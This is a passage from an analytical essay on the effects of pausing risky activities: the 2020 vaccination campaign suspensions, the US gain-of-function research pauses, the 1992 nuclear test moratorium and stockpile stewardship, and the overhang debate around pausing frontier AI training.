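Wild polio, which Zaffran had expected to rebound, had already surged before the pause. Chard, Datta and colleagues (2020), in *Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, report 54 cases in the first three months of 2020, compared with 12 in the same months of 2019. Bigouette, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, put the total for 2020 at 140. That leaves about 86 cases for the last nine months of the year, roughly half as many as in those months of 2019.

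Wild polio was still endemic in two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Cases in Afghanistan rose from 29 in 2019 to 56 in 2020, while cases in Pakistan fell from 147 to 84. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Mbaeyi, Baig and colleagues, 2021) reports only one case in Pakistan in 2021 up to 25 August. Monitoring got worse during the pandemic, as GPEI (2020) acknowledged in August 2020, so some cases that year probably went unrecorded. But a large hidden epidemic in Pakistan would probably have shown up in 2021. Restrictions on travel and contact may also have slowed the spread of polio.

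There are more signs of harm from vaccine-derived polio. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can regain its ability to paralyse if it circulates for long among people who are not fully vaccinated, and vaccination campaigns are the usual way to stop it. In 2020, 32 countries reported such outbreaks. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Hsu, Rehman and colleagues, 2020) reports 59 cases in Pakistan by mid-September, up from 22 in 2019. However, health workers first detected that outbreak in July 2019, so the 2019 figure covers only about half a year.

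Recent cases of wild polio have more to do with another ban. In September 2024 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan, though vaccinators may still work at mosques and other fixed sites. Afghanistan had two cases in 2022 and six in 2023. It had 21 in 2025 and 42 in 2026 by late October, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). Pakistan, where teams still go door to door, had 31 cases in 2025 and nine in 2026 by early November, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). Polio numbers fluctuate a lot, and malnutrition and public ignorance of the disease also contribute to Afghanistan's cases. Still, the contrast suggests that fixed sites are a poor substitute for home visits.

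### Measles after the pause

An estimated 11 million people caught measles in 2024, nearly 800,000 more than in 2019, according to the Measles & Rubella Partnership's *Measles Cases Surge as Immunization Coverage Stalls and Funding Falls*. Large or disruptive outbreaks hit 59 countries, almost three times as many as in 2021. One would expect this timing if social distancing had suppressed measles while the number of susceptible children grew.

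The regional pattern fits less well. Compared with 2019, cases in 2024 were 86 percent higher in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, 47 percent higher in Europe and 42 percent higher in South-East Asia. But in Africa, where many countries rely on mass campaigns, cases fell by 40 percent and deaths by half, according to PAHO's *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge*. PAHO, the health agency for the Americas, attributes this partly to rising vaccination coverage. Measles comes in waves, so comparing with a single year can mislead, but if the suspended campaigns were the main cause of the later outbreaks, Africa should have done worse than Europe.

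The most recent figures, for 2025, show about 9.8 million measles cases and 72,000 deaths, the fewest deaths on record, according to The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters* (2026). But first-dose coverage was 84 percent, still below the 86 percent of 2019, and 59 countries again had large or disruptive outbreaks. In November 2026 the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status, according to Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026).

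The United States had more than 5,400 measles cases in 2026, in its worst outbreak in over three decades. The campaigns suspended in 2020 are very unlikely to have caused it, because American children get their measles vaccine at ordinary medical appointments. Kate O'Brien, who heads WHO's vaccine work, says misinformation contributes significantly to parents' confusion about vaccines. Medical experts accuse the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, of encouraging distrust.

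### Whether the 2020 suspension was worth it

In March 2020 nobody knew how easily vaccination teams would spread the coronavirus, and protective equipment was scarce. A pause of two or three months was a reasonable precaution, and it probably did little harm where a campaign followed soon after.

The case for waiting longer was weak. Modelling cited by Gaythorpe and colleagues suggested that campaigns for children under five would cause only small, temporary increases in coronavirus infections, especially if teams had protective equipment and avoided the local peak. Most of the harm from the suspension probably came from campaigns that countries had not reinstated by the end of 2021. Whether the suspension saved lives overall is uncertain, because nobody has counted the Covid-19 deaths it prevented.

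## Pauses on research with dangerous pathogens, 2014 to 2017 and since 2025

Since 2014, the United States has twice paused funding for *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists change a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They do this partly to prepare vaccines, treatments and surveillance for strains that could arise naturally, but scientists disagree about whether the riskiest of these experiments protect anyone.

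### Experiments that make a virus worse

"Gain of function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. It can be as simple as getting a higher yield from a vaccine strain, as Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* points out. The dispute is about a much smaller group of experiments. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published papers describing how they had made H5N1, a deadly bird flu, more contagious between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research.

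Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* explains the reasoning behind such research. If one sample of bird flu from the wild has a new mutation and another has a different one, a virus with both could emerge naturally. A laboratory can build the double mutant first and find out whether it survives, how ill it makes an animal, and whether it spreads. If it spreads, health officials know which mutations to look for, but the laboratory now holds a dangerous virus that may not exist anywhere else.

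### The funding pause of October 2014

In 2014 government laboratories in the US had accidents with anthrax and bird flu. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that had jumped from animals to people. Work under existing contracts had to stop, and officials asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily.

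In answers to researchers' questions, the U.S. Government (2014) said the pause did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or flu surveillance that did not strengthen the virus. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, first identified 18 projects that might be affected. The final number was 21, and NIH exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS, according to The Blaze (2017). CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reports that seven of the ten had permission within about two months.

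The MERS projects show why the exemptions were needed. MERS does not make ordinary mice ill, so laboratories could not use them to test vaccines and drugs. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, was altering the virus to make mice ill, and the pause applied because mice are mammals. Baric told WFDD that mice do not sneeze and so do not spread the virus through the air, and that adapting it to mice makes it less able to infect human cells. NIH answered that a change that makes a virus worse in one mammal might make it worse in people. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, agreed with including the coronaviruses but worried most about experiments that would help them spread between humans. Baric knew of no laboratory attempting such an experiment.

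Coronavirus researchers defended their work at a public meeting in December 2014. They persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, and the next day several of them heard that they could resume, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Exemptions were meant for urgent work, but Inglesby was convinced because nobody was trying to make these viruses more contagious in humans. The exemptions seem to have corrected a definition of the paused research that was too broad. Fouchier did not apply for one. He asked the government to specify more precisely which experiments worried it, and much of his work stayed on hold until the pause ended.

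### Three years instead of one

The government had planned to take six months to review the risks and benefits and three more to write a policy. Its advisory board on biosecurity commissioned a 1,000-page assessment and finished its recommendations in June 2016, 20 months after the pause began. The policy took another 18 months. In the chimney model, a ban that outlasts its review only adds harm. Here the new rules were part of the pause's benefit, so some delay after the review made sense, but 18 months was hard to justify when the plan had allowed three.

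The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a panel to review proposals to create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the panel's eight criteria. They require, among other things, that the benefits justify the risks, that the laboratory can respond quickly to an accident, and that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

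Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the framework a small step forward but saw a loophole in the last criterion. He argued that if researchers ask whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, their project will always pass, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. Inglesby wanted to see the framework working before the pause ended. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, thought little had changed, because NIH had been approving such projects case by case all along.

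### The suspensions of 2025

The government wrote broader oversight rules in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order meant to strengthen oversight, which required the 2024 rules to be revised or replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In July the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that, until this happened, it was unclear whether the older rules still applied.

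The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin. This covered research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects, or making it resistant to useful drugs. The stated reasons were that earlier oversight had been too weak and that NIH had funded research in China and other countries where nobody could expect safety rules to be enforced. The order says Covid-19 revealed the risk of such practices, although the origin of that pandemic is still disputed.

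NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) gave researchers 12 days in June to check all their projects against this definition. The order let agencies make exceptions if they reported them to the White House science office, but NIH would not accept requests for exceptions.

By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), a health advocacy organisation that opposed the suspensions, counted at least 22 tuberculosis research awards among them. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

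Twelve of the tuberculosis awards came under the clause on drug resistance. Researchers often study how a bacterium resists a drug by exposing it to the drug and examining the survivors. Those survivors are resistant, so on a literal reading of the clause the experiment produces one of the seven outcomes. Treatment Action Group replied that the studies deal with resistance already found in patients' infections, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

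NIH staff had read the definition more narrowly. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's infectious disease institute was supposed to list every project that could fall under the definition, but its staff removed projects from their list that they judged not to be dangerous. Memoli told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

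Memoli chose to stop everything doubtful and sort it out afterwards, which is reasonable in an emergency if the sorting is quick. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but the government did not release it until 28 July 2026.

### The position in late 2026

The new policy permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It creates a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund if an independent body first reviews it and finds it falls outside the ban. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the review body should decide within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days for work critical to national security or needed in a declared health or farming emergency.

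| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any biological agent |
| What stops a project | It would probably make the virus more harmful or transmissible in mammals | It seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences | Much the same, plus a "substantial risk" of an outcome |
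| Way to continue | Agency head finds the work urgently necessary | None at NIH | Review finds that the work is not in the banned category |
| Planned length | Under 12 months | About 4 months | Permanent, with a review at least every 4 years |
| Actual length | 38 months | 18 months by November 2026 | |

The suspension continues until the review body exists and the agencies have issued their own guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines that fell on 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the guidance, and confirmed that flagged projects would stay paused until then. Another passage gives agencies until mid-January 2027. By mid-November there was no sign that the suspensions had ended, and a summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, doesn't mention an end to them.

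NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the ban fulfils a promise to the public. He said the policy strengthens oversight and lets NIH-supported science continue to improve health (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against risky experiments, welcomed the ban and also the second category, because no list can anticipate everything researchers will try (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Other infectious disease experts warned that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (Infection Control Today, 2026, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*).

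### Whether the experiments protect anyone

Supporters of a pause worry mostly about human error. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks the most likely accident is a laboratory worker unknowingly catching an enhanced virus and carrying it outside, which better air filters would not prevent. Lipsitch adds that the experiments have done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. Every strain in nature is different, so researchers can learn little about one strain by studying another.

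Opponents reply that the same changes in pathogens can arise in nature, where no safety rules apply. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity board when the 2014 pause ended, argued that more dangerous strains of flu are certain to evolve and that research can help people recognise and counter them. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, thinks the work can be done safely. He wants to know, for example, what would allow Ebola to spread through the air, but he does not want the answer published as a blueprint.

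The two sides are partly talking about different work. Ebright and Lipsitch object to creating viruses that could cause a pandemic, while most of the complaints in 2025 were about ordinary studies of diseases that are already widespread. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the first kind of work. It helps only if the laboratory finds the right mutations, surveillance detects them in the wild, and somebody acts on the warning in time. Even Inglesby, who favours strong preparation for pandemics, noted serious debate about whether such projects help surveillance. But one infected worker could be enough to start a pandemic if the virus spreads well.

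Pausing research on bird flu does not make the natural threat grow the way tar builds up in an unswept chimney. The hazard rate stays roughly the same, and the public loses whatever reduction the research would have brought. Tuberculosis is closer to the chimney, because the bacterium evolves resistance under treatment and doctors need new drugs to keep pace.

### What either pause delayed or prevented

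There seems to be no evidence that either pause prevented an accident or delayed a specific vaccine, drug or test.

Even if the 2014 pause was very valuable, one would not expect to see accidents that it prevented. It stopped 11 projects for about three years, or 35 project-years. Suppose, for illustration, that each project-year carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 10 million people. Without the pause, there would still have been a 99.65 percent chance of no such pandemic, but the expected toll would have been 35,000 deaths. If the chance was instead 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would have been 35 deaths. Fouchier predicted in 2014 that a numerical analysis would be "close to impossible" and that somebody would have to make a judgement call.

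The pause may only have moved some of the risk abroad. As it dragged on, scientists wondered whether foreign laboratories outside the funding rules would do the work instead, according to KAXE's *NIH Lifts Ban on Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). A pandemic that starts abroad threatens the same people, so in Graham and Wiener's terms this would be a risk offset. The pause only postponed other experiments. Kawaoka spent it studying mutations in a system without live virus, and when it ended he planned to propose testing how they affect the virus's replication.

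That also makes Kawaoka's laboratory an example of a partial substitute, which kept some research going safely. Discover noted that the restart came too late for other projects because the research was out of date. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist then at Boston University, said nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have moved the field forward.

The claims about 2025 are stronger, but the evidence for them is not much better. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH that stopping standard tuberculosis experiments was "halting the development of new drugs, diagnostics and treatments", but it did not name a drug. Treatment Action Group describes the suspended awards as basic science in search of targets for future drugs and vaccines, so any delay to a treatment would probably not show for years.

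The harm could still be large. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. If the suspended awards together had a 1 percent chance of leading to a treatment that cut deaths by 5 percent, and the suspension delays that treatment by 16 months, the expected toll is about 870 lives. The letter also warns that researchers may leave the field, which would prolong the delay after funding resumes.

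These made-up figures cannot show whether either pause was worthwhile, but they help to distinguish between them. The 2014 pause probably did little harm, because it covered few projects and quickly let those with the clearest use resume. Whether it did much good depends on a probability that nobody knows. The suspension of the tuberculosis studies is harder to defend. Laboratories had done such experiments for more than 40 years, resistant strains already circulate, and one more experiment is presumably much less likely to cause a disaster than work on a flu virus to which people have no immunity. Reviewers could have examined the studies while the work continued.

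### How the wording decides what counts as protection

A mouse-adapted MERS virus is both a more harmful pathogen and a tool for testing vaccines. A ban on creating it counts as stopping a danger or stopping safety work, depending on which description the rule uses. The same difficulty arises in writing rules that exempt safety research from an AI pause.

The 2014 rule relied on what scientists could "reasonably" anticipate, so officials had to predict the results of experiments nobody had done. The people best able to make such predictions are often those who want to do the experiment, or colleagues who fund it. NIH stopped Baric's mouse experiments at the start of the pause, but later in the pause one of its committees allowed work on hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a report by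 the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Some of the hybrids later proved more harmful in mice with human genes, and critics said the pause should have covered the work.

The 2026 policy states that it does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures, but this exemption is limited. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh a project's contribution to countermeasures against its possible harm. According to the opening section, research whose risks clearly exceed its benefits should not happen "in any circumstances", and the review body may approve a project only if it falls outside the banned category.

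Whether a study that produces drug-resistant tuberculosis can proceed will probably depend on whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. A reviewer will allow the study if they expect it to add just one more resistant strain to the many in circulation, but may block it if they think an untreatable strain could escape. The study is unlikely to qualify for the fast route, which requires a declared emergency or a need critical to national security, because tuberculosis kills at about the same rate every year.

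## The US halt to nuclear test explosions and the programme that replaced them

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in September 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and had not resumed by the autumn of 2026. Officials had warned that a halt would let faults build up in warheads that nobody could check. Congress responded by exempting a few tests a year. The government never used the exemption, and instead developed a programme to look after the warheads without exploding any.

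### What the tests were for

A hydrogen bomb works in two stages. In the first, called the *primary*, ordinary explosives squeeze a ball or shell of plutonium, the *pit*, until a nuclear chain reaction starts. The primary's energy then sets off the second stage, which supplies most of a large bomb's power. If the primary is too weak, the second stage fails completely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*.

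Many tests helped designers develop new weapons. Others checked whether a warhead would explode as intended (reliability) or stay inert in a crash or fire (safety). The American safety standard required that an accident have almost no chance of releasing more nuclear energy than 4 pounds of high explosive would.

The Congressional Record for 3 August 1992, when the Senate debated testing, reprints a government list of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but bomber crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium. Another bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two bombs. Senator Bennett Johnston told the Senate the fall had set off five of the six safety switches on one of them.

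Engineers knew how to make such accidents less dangerous. They could use an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, a pit that keeps its plutonium from escaping in a fire, and better electrical safeguards. But these features changed the warhead, and designers wanted to explode a changed warhead to make sure it still worked.

### What officials feared in 1992

Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, wrote to the Senate that a permanent ban assumed no safety or reliability problem would appear after 1996, and that history suggested otherwise. The energy secretary warned that staff would leave the Nevada test site, which would make testing hard to resume. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, objected that nobody could resolve an unexpected fault without testing.

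Senator Bob Smith gave the best figures on that side. About a third of American weapon types since 1958 had needed more tests after their development was complete. In two of the eight tests in fiscal 1991, the primary produced about half the expected energy. One of the first six tests in fiscal 1992 fell short by nearly a factor of ten.

These results show that designers understood their weapons less well than they thought, but not that warheads go bad in storage. Smith did not say how many of the surprises involved new designs. Senator Claiborne Pell cited testimony that reliability is mainly a problem in a weapon's early years, and the country had no plans for new warheads. George Mitchell, the majority leader, added that the government had conducted no reliability tests between 1964 and 1981.

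The safety argument was less urgent than it sounded. An assistant defence secretary had testified in March that the Air Force and Navy saw too little evidence to justify changing the warheads on their ballistic missiles. Most of the 32 accidents involved aircraft, and the military had since taken its bombers off alert, which reduced the danger without any test.

### The exemption nobody used

The Senate voted 68 to 26 for a halt. In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) called the bill's testing section "highly objectionable", but he signed the bill because it also funded many other things, including a particle accelerator he wanted.

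The US Congress's *Public Law 102-377* (1992) banned tests for nine months, until July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, with no more than five in any reporting period of about a year. The tests had to be of warheads with newly installed safety features, with two exceptions in each period. One test could check the reliability of another weapon if the president certified that this was vital and Congress did not object, and Britain could conduct one test, which counted towards the limit. After September 1996 all tests had to stop unless another country conducted one.

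Senator Sam Nunn saw that if the safety tests were necessary, the nine-month pause used up time that engineers needed before the deadline.

The United States conducted none of the 15 tests and probably missed at least one safety improvement as a result. Raymond Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, had estimated that four tests at most would let the Navy adopt a safer warhead for its Trident missiles. However, the Navy might not have made the change anyway, since it had earlier turned down the safer explosive because it was heavier and would shorten the missiles' range.

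In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests but never ratified it. North Korea has tested since then, which would have lifted the American ban under the law's original wording. The halt has therefore continued largely by choice.

### How stockpile stewardship works

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* describes how the government turned from designing new warheads to preserving the old ones and learning to assess them without explosions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, now runs this work, which it calls *stockpile stewardship*.

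Technicians take some warheads apart every year and look for cracks, corrosion and failing components. They replace worn parts and sometimes refurbish all the warheads of one type to extend their lives. Physicists carry out *subcritical experiments*, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They feed the measurements into computer simulations, which they check against the records of past tests. Each year the heads of the weapons laboratories report on the condition of every type of warhead and on whether any problem requires a test explosion.

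The assessments compare a warhead's *margin* with its *uncertainty*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the second stage needs 100 units of energy from the primary, and that the simulation predicts 130, give or take 10. The margin is 30, three times the uncertainty. If ageing reduces the prediction by 0.2 units a year, the margin will be 20 after 50 years. If scientists also become less sure how old plutonium behaves, and the uncertainty grows to 20, the margin will only just cover it.

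The accumulated hazard here therefore comes partly from physical decay and partly from uncertainty. Tests reduced the uncertainty but never slowed the decay. Stewardship can address both, because experiments narrow the uncertainty and engineers can widen the margin by adjusting the gas that boosts the primary.

The programme that replaced testing is expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts regular funding for NNSA's weapons work at $20.4 billion in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 at $27.4 billion. Much of that pays for factories and warhead modernisation. Research and engineering, which includes subcritical experiments and studies of plutonium, receives $3.3 billion in 2026. In 1992 Senator Alan Cranston estimated that a year without tests would save just under $500 million, or roughly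 $1 billion in today's money. These figures do not cover the same things, since the laboratories also did research when they were testing.

### Whether the hazard built up

Plutonium is radioactive, and each decaying atom damages the metal around it. Some of the damage repairs itself. To see the effects early, scientists make artificially aged samples by mixing in a form of plutonium that decays faster.

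In 2006 JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the government, concluded that most types of primary would last at least 100 years, compared with earlier estimates of 45 to 60 years. For the other types, NNSA said it had proposed remedies or was already applying them. The average pit is now about 43 years old, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*.

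JASON was less reassuring in a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) passed on to Congress. JASON saw no impending problem, but it found that the laboratories had not given studies of ageing enough priority over the previous decade, and it warned that the simulations might not be valid for old pits. It urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible", because even under the best conditions some warheads would end up with pits 80 years old.

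The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, and NNSA wants to make 80 pits a year. Replacing the pits in all of them at that rate would take about 46 years, by which time the last pits from the 1980s would be around 90 years old. The test moratorium did not cause this backlog, because the main pit factory, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, closed in 1989, three years before the last test.

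The latest study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), reports that some effects of ageing have appeared in experiments since 2010. The changes are gradual and do not cast doubt on present performance. The panel now recommends a capacity to make pits that "may be needed", which is milder than its 2019 advice. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* suggests this may weaken the case for large-scale production.

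The yearly assessments are classified. In its testimony on the 2026 budget, NNSA told Congress that the stockpile "remains safe, secure, reliable, and effective". One would expect NNSA to say so, and JASON is a more credible source because it has criticised the laboratories before. But JASON depends on the laboratories for its information, and nobody outside can check the classified details. The public evidence suggests that the hazard has grown slowly and that the programme has mostly kept up with it.

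### What simulation may miss

The most serious remaining doubt is about the simulations. Their creators checked them against explosions of fairly young warheads, and nobody has ever exploded an 80-year-old pit. NNSA is building a machine in Nevada to image plutonium in the last moments of compression, but construction is behind schedule. JASON wants experiments there before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

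Repairs can add to the problem. JASON's 2019 letter advised care with changes such as modifying the explosive, because they could take a warhead further from the design that the old tests had certified. Each repair may be sensible, but enough of them would make the warhead somewhat different from the one that was tested.

Nearly all the remaining staff with first-hand experience of testing will also soon retire, since someone who worked on the last test at the age of 25 is now about 59. GAO notes that stewardship depends on skilled workers and on facilities that are often decades old. It is hard to judge how much the loss of experience matters. The designers who were wrong by a factor of ten in 1992 had plenty of testing experience, but they learned of their error only from the test. Without tests, their successors may not discover similar errors.

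The danger is a fault that affects every warhead of one type, and JASON recommends keeping several types partly for this reason. A fault in a single warhead would matter little in a stockpile of thousands.

### The 2025 instruction to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump told the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Energy Department tests them, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant testing missiles.

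Officials' statements since then have not settled the matter. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the government had not decided what form testing would take, and he did not rule out underground explosions (Mediafax, *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*). Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA until 2025, found the plans very unclear (Charter 97, *NYT*, 2026). The April 2026 budget request had no line for nuclear tests (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026). That month Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress that the agency would no longer be only a scientific steward and needed to restore its capacity to produce weapons.

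On 30 September 2026, NNSA staff set off a large chemical explosion in a cavity about 300 metres underground in Nevada. They used a cavity because it muffles the shock and could hide a secret nuclear test. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would help it detect small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the work to American claims that China is testing in this way. After the experiment, the US government still had not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

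DiNanno argues that the United States should test because Russia and China do so secretly, which puts it at an "intolerable" disadvantage. Both countries deny this, and some independent analysts dispute it. Even if he is right, his argument does not depend on any fault in an American warhead, so it is unrelated to the fears of 1992. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow a full US test with their own and so catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has already conducted more than 1,000 tests, so it has less to learn from another round than most of its rivals do.

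The halt has probably done more good than harm. It delayed or prevented some safety improvements and left more doubt about old warheads than testing would have. But the decay it was expected to hide has been slow, and the United States benefits when almost no country tests because it has the most test data.

### Why a substitute was possible

A test explosion destroys one warhead and gives engineers information, but it does not make the other warheads safer. Engineers can get much of that information in other ways, including simulation. During the polio boycott in Kano, by contrast, nothing took the vaccine's place in immunising children.

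Scientists also had time to spend a decade on an experiment, because the pits decayed slowly and would last for several more decades, whereas the styrene at Visakhapatnam became dangerous within weeks. The money went to existing laboratories with staff, equipment and political support. An emergency ban usually has neither advantage. Officials announce it within days, often before anyone has worked out what the stopped activity was protecting against, and nobody has approved a budget for a substitute.

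The danger can be measured only in some cases. Weapons scientists can compare margin with uncertainty, and health agencies can estimate how many children are unvaccinated, but the Forest Service could not say how much damage a delayed burn would cause.

A regular check is much easier to copy. The laboratories must report every year whether they need a test, and the U.S. Code's *Chapter 602* requires the government's annual stockpile plan to cover readiness to conduct one. If the substitute for testing fails, the laboratories have a duty to say so and the country has a way to resume testing. Even an official who has to impose a ban overnight can appoint someone to measure the danger and set a date for the first report.

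## Pausing the training of stronger AI models

A company *trains* an AI model by running vast amounts of data through a program on thousands of chips and adjusting the program until it performs well. A *frontier model* is one that is among the most capable yet built. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest on the market. Thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused.

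Critics replied that a pause could eventually make AI more dangerous, as fire suppression probably did with dry forests. The comparison only partly works, because mild fires remove fuel, while training a stronger model removes no existing danger and creates a new one, which a pause holds off while it lasts. In this respect, a training pause is more like the 2014 halt on enhancing bird flu.

Any danger that builds up during a training pause must come from activities the pause doesn't stop. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better algorithms, which let the same chips produce a stronger model. People keep using existing models, sometimes to do harm, and rivals outside the pause keep training.

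Weaker models may partly serve the same purpose as mild fires, because when one misbehaves, the damage is limited and people learn from it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that after a pause the world might face much stronger systems without this practice.

### The overhang argument of 2023

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI models. The compute that piles up during a pause is called a compute overhang. The compute behind the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a laboratory's supply of chips grows at that rate, it will have four times as many after a one-year pause. It can then go straight to training the largest model in a series that it would otherwise have trained one at a time, each somewhat larger than the last. Without the pause, it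 could have stopped if one of the earlier models behaved badly.

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that gradual progress is safer because researchers learn how to control AI by working with each new model. A pause would interrupt this learning while chips and algorithms kept improving, so progress would be abrupt once the pause ended. She also doubted that any realistic pause would cover chip making or bind every country.

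In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that campaigning for a pause could plausibly lead to one that never ended, and that this would probably be bad. Better chips and algorithms make a dangerous model cheaper to train every year, so governments would have to keep tightening their controls to maintain the same ban.

Scott Alexander summarised the debate that autumn in *Pause For Thought*. He found hardly anyone willing to defend a plain six-month pause, even among people who had signed the letter. One reason was overhang, and another was that less careful developers could use the time to catch up.

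People who favour a pause have several answers, one of which is to make it longer. An overhang only matters if the pause ends before people know how to make strong models safe, so it is a stronger objection to a six-month pause than to one that lasts until somebody has solved that problem. Barnett's worry, however, applies in full to the longer pause. Governments could also restrict the supply of chips. This would be easier than policing algorithms, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, but it would be expensive and unpopular.

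The pause could instead end gradually. Suppose a one-year pause has left laboratories with four times the compute, their supply still doubles every six months, and a rule lets the largest training run double every three months. The laboratories would then need another year to use up the overhang. Training runs would still grow at twice the usual pace, but they would pass through the intermediate sizes instead of skipping them.

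A pause can help less than hoped without doing harm. If an overhang lets laboratories make up seven months of a twelve-month pause, the pause has still delayed the most dangerous models by five months. It does harm only if the faster progress afterwards is more dangerous than steady progress would have been, by enough to outweigh the benefits of the delay. Much of the 2023 debate treated limited benefit and harm as the same objection.

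Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in technology, looked for historical precedents in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). An overhang would be a case in which people stopped developing a technology, its inputs kept improving, and performance then jumped to where it would have been without the pause. He found no clear example, which should lower one's confidence that overhangs are a general law. But people have rarely stopped developing a technology for long while its main input quadrupled every year, so he could easily have found none even if the argument about AI is right.

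### State hazard and step hazard

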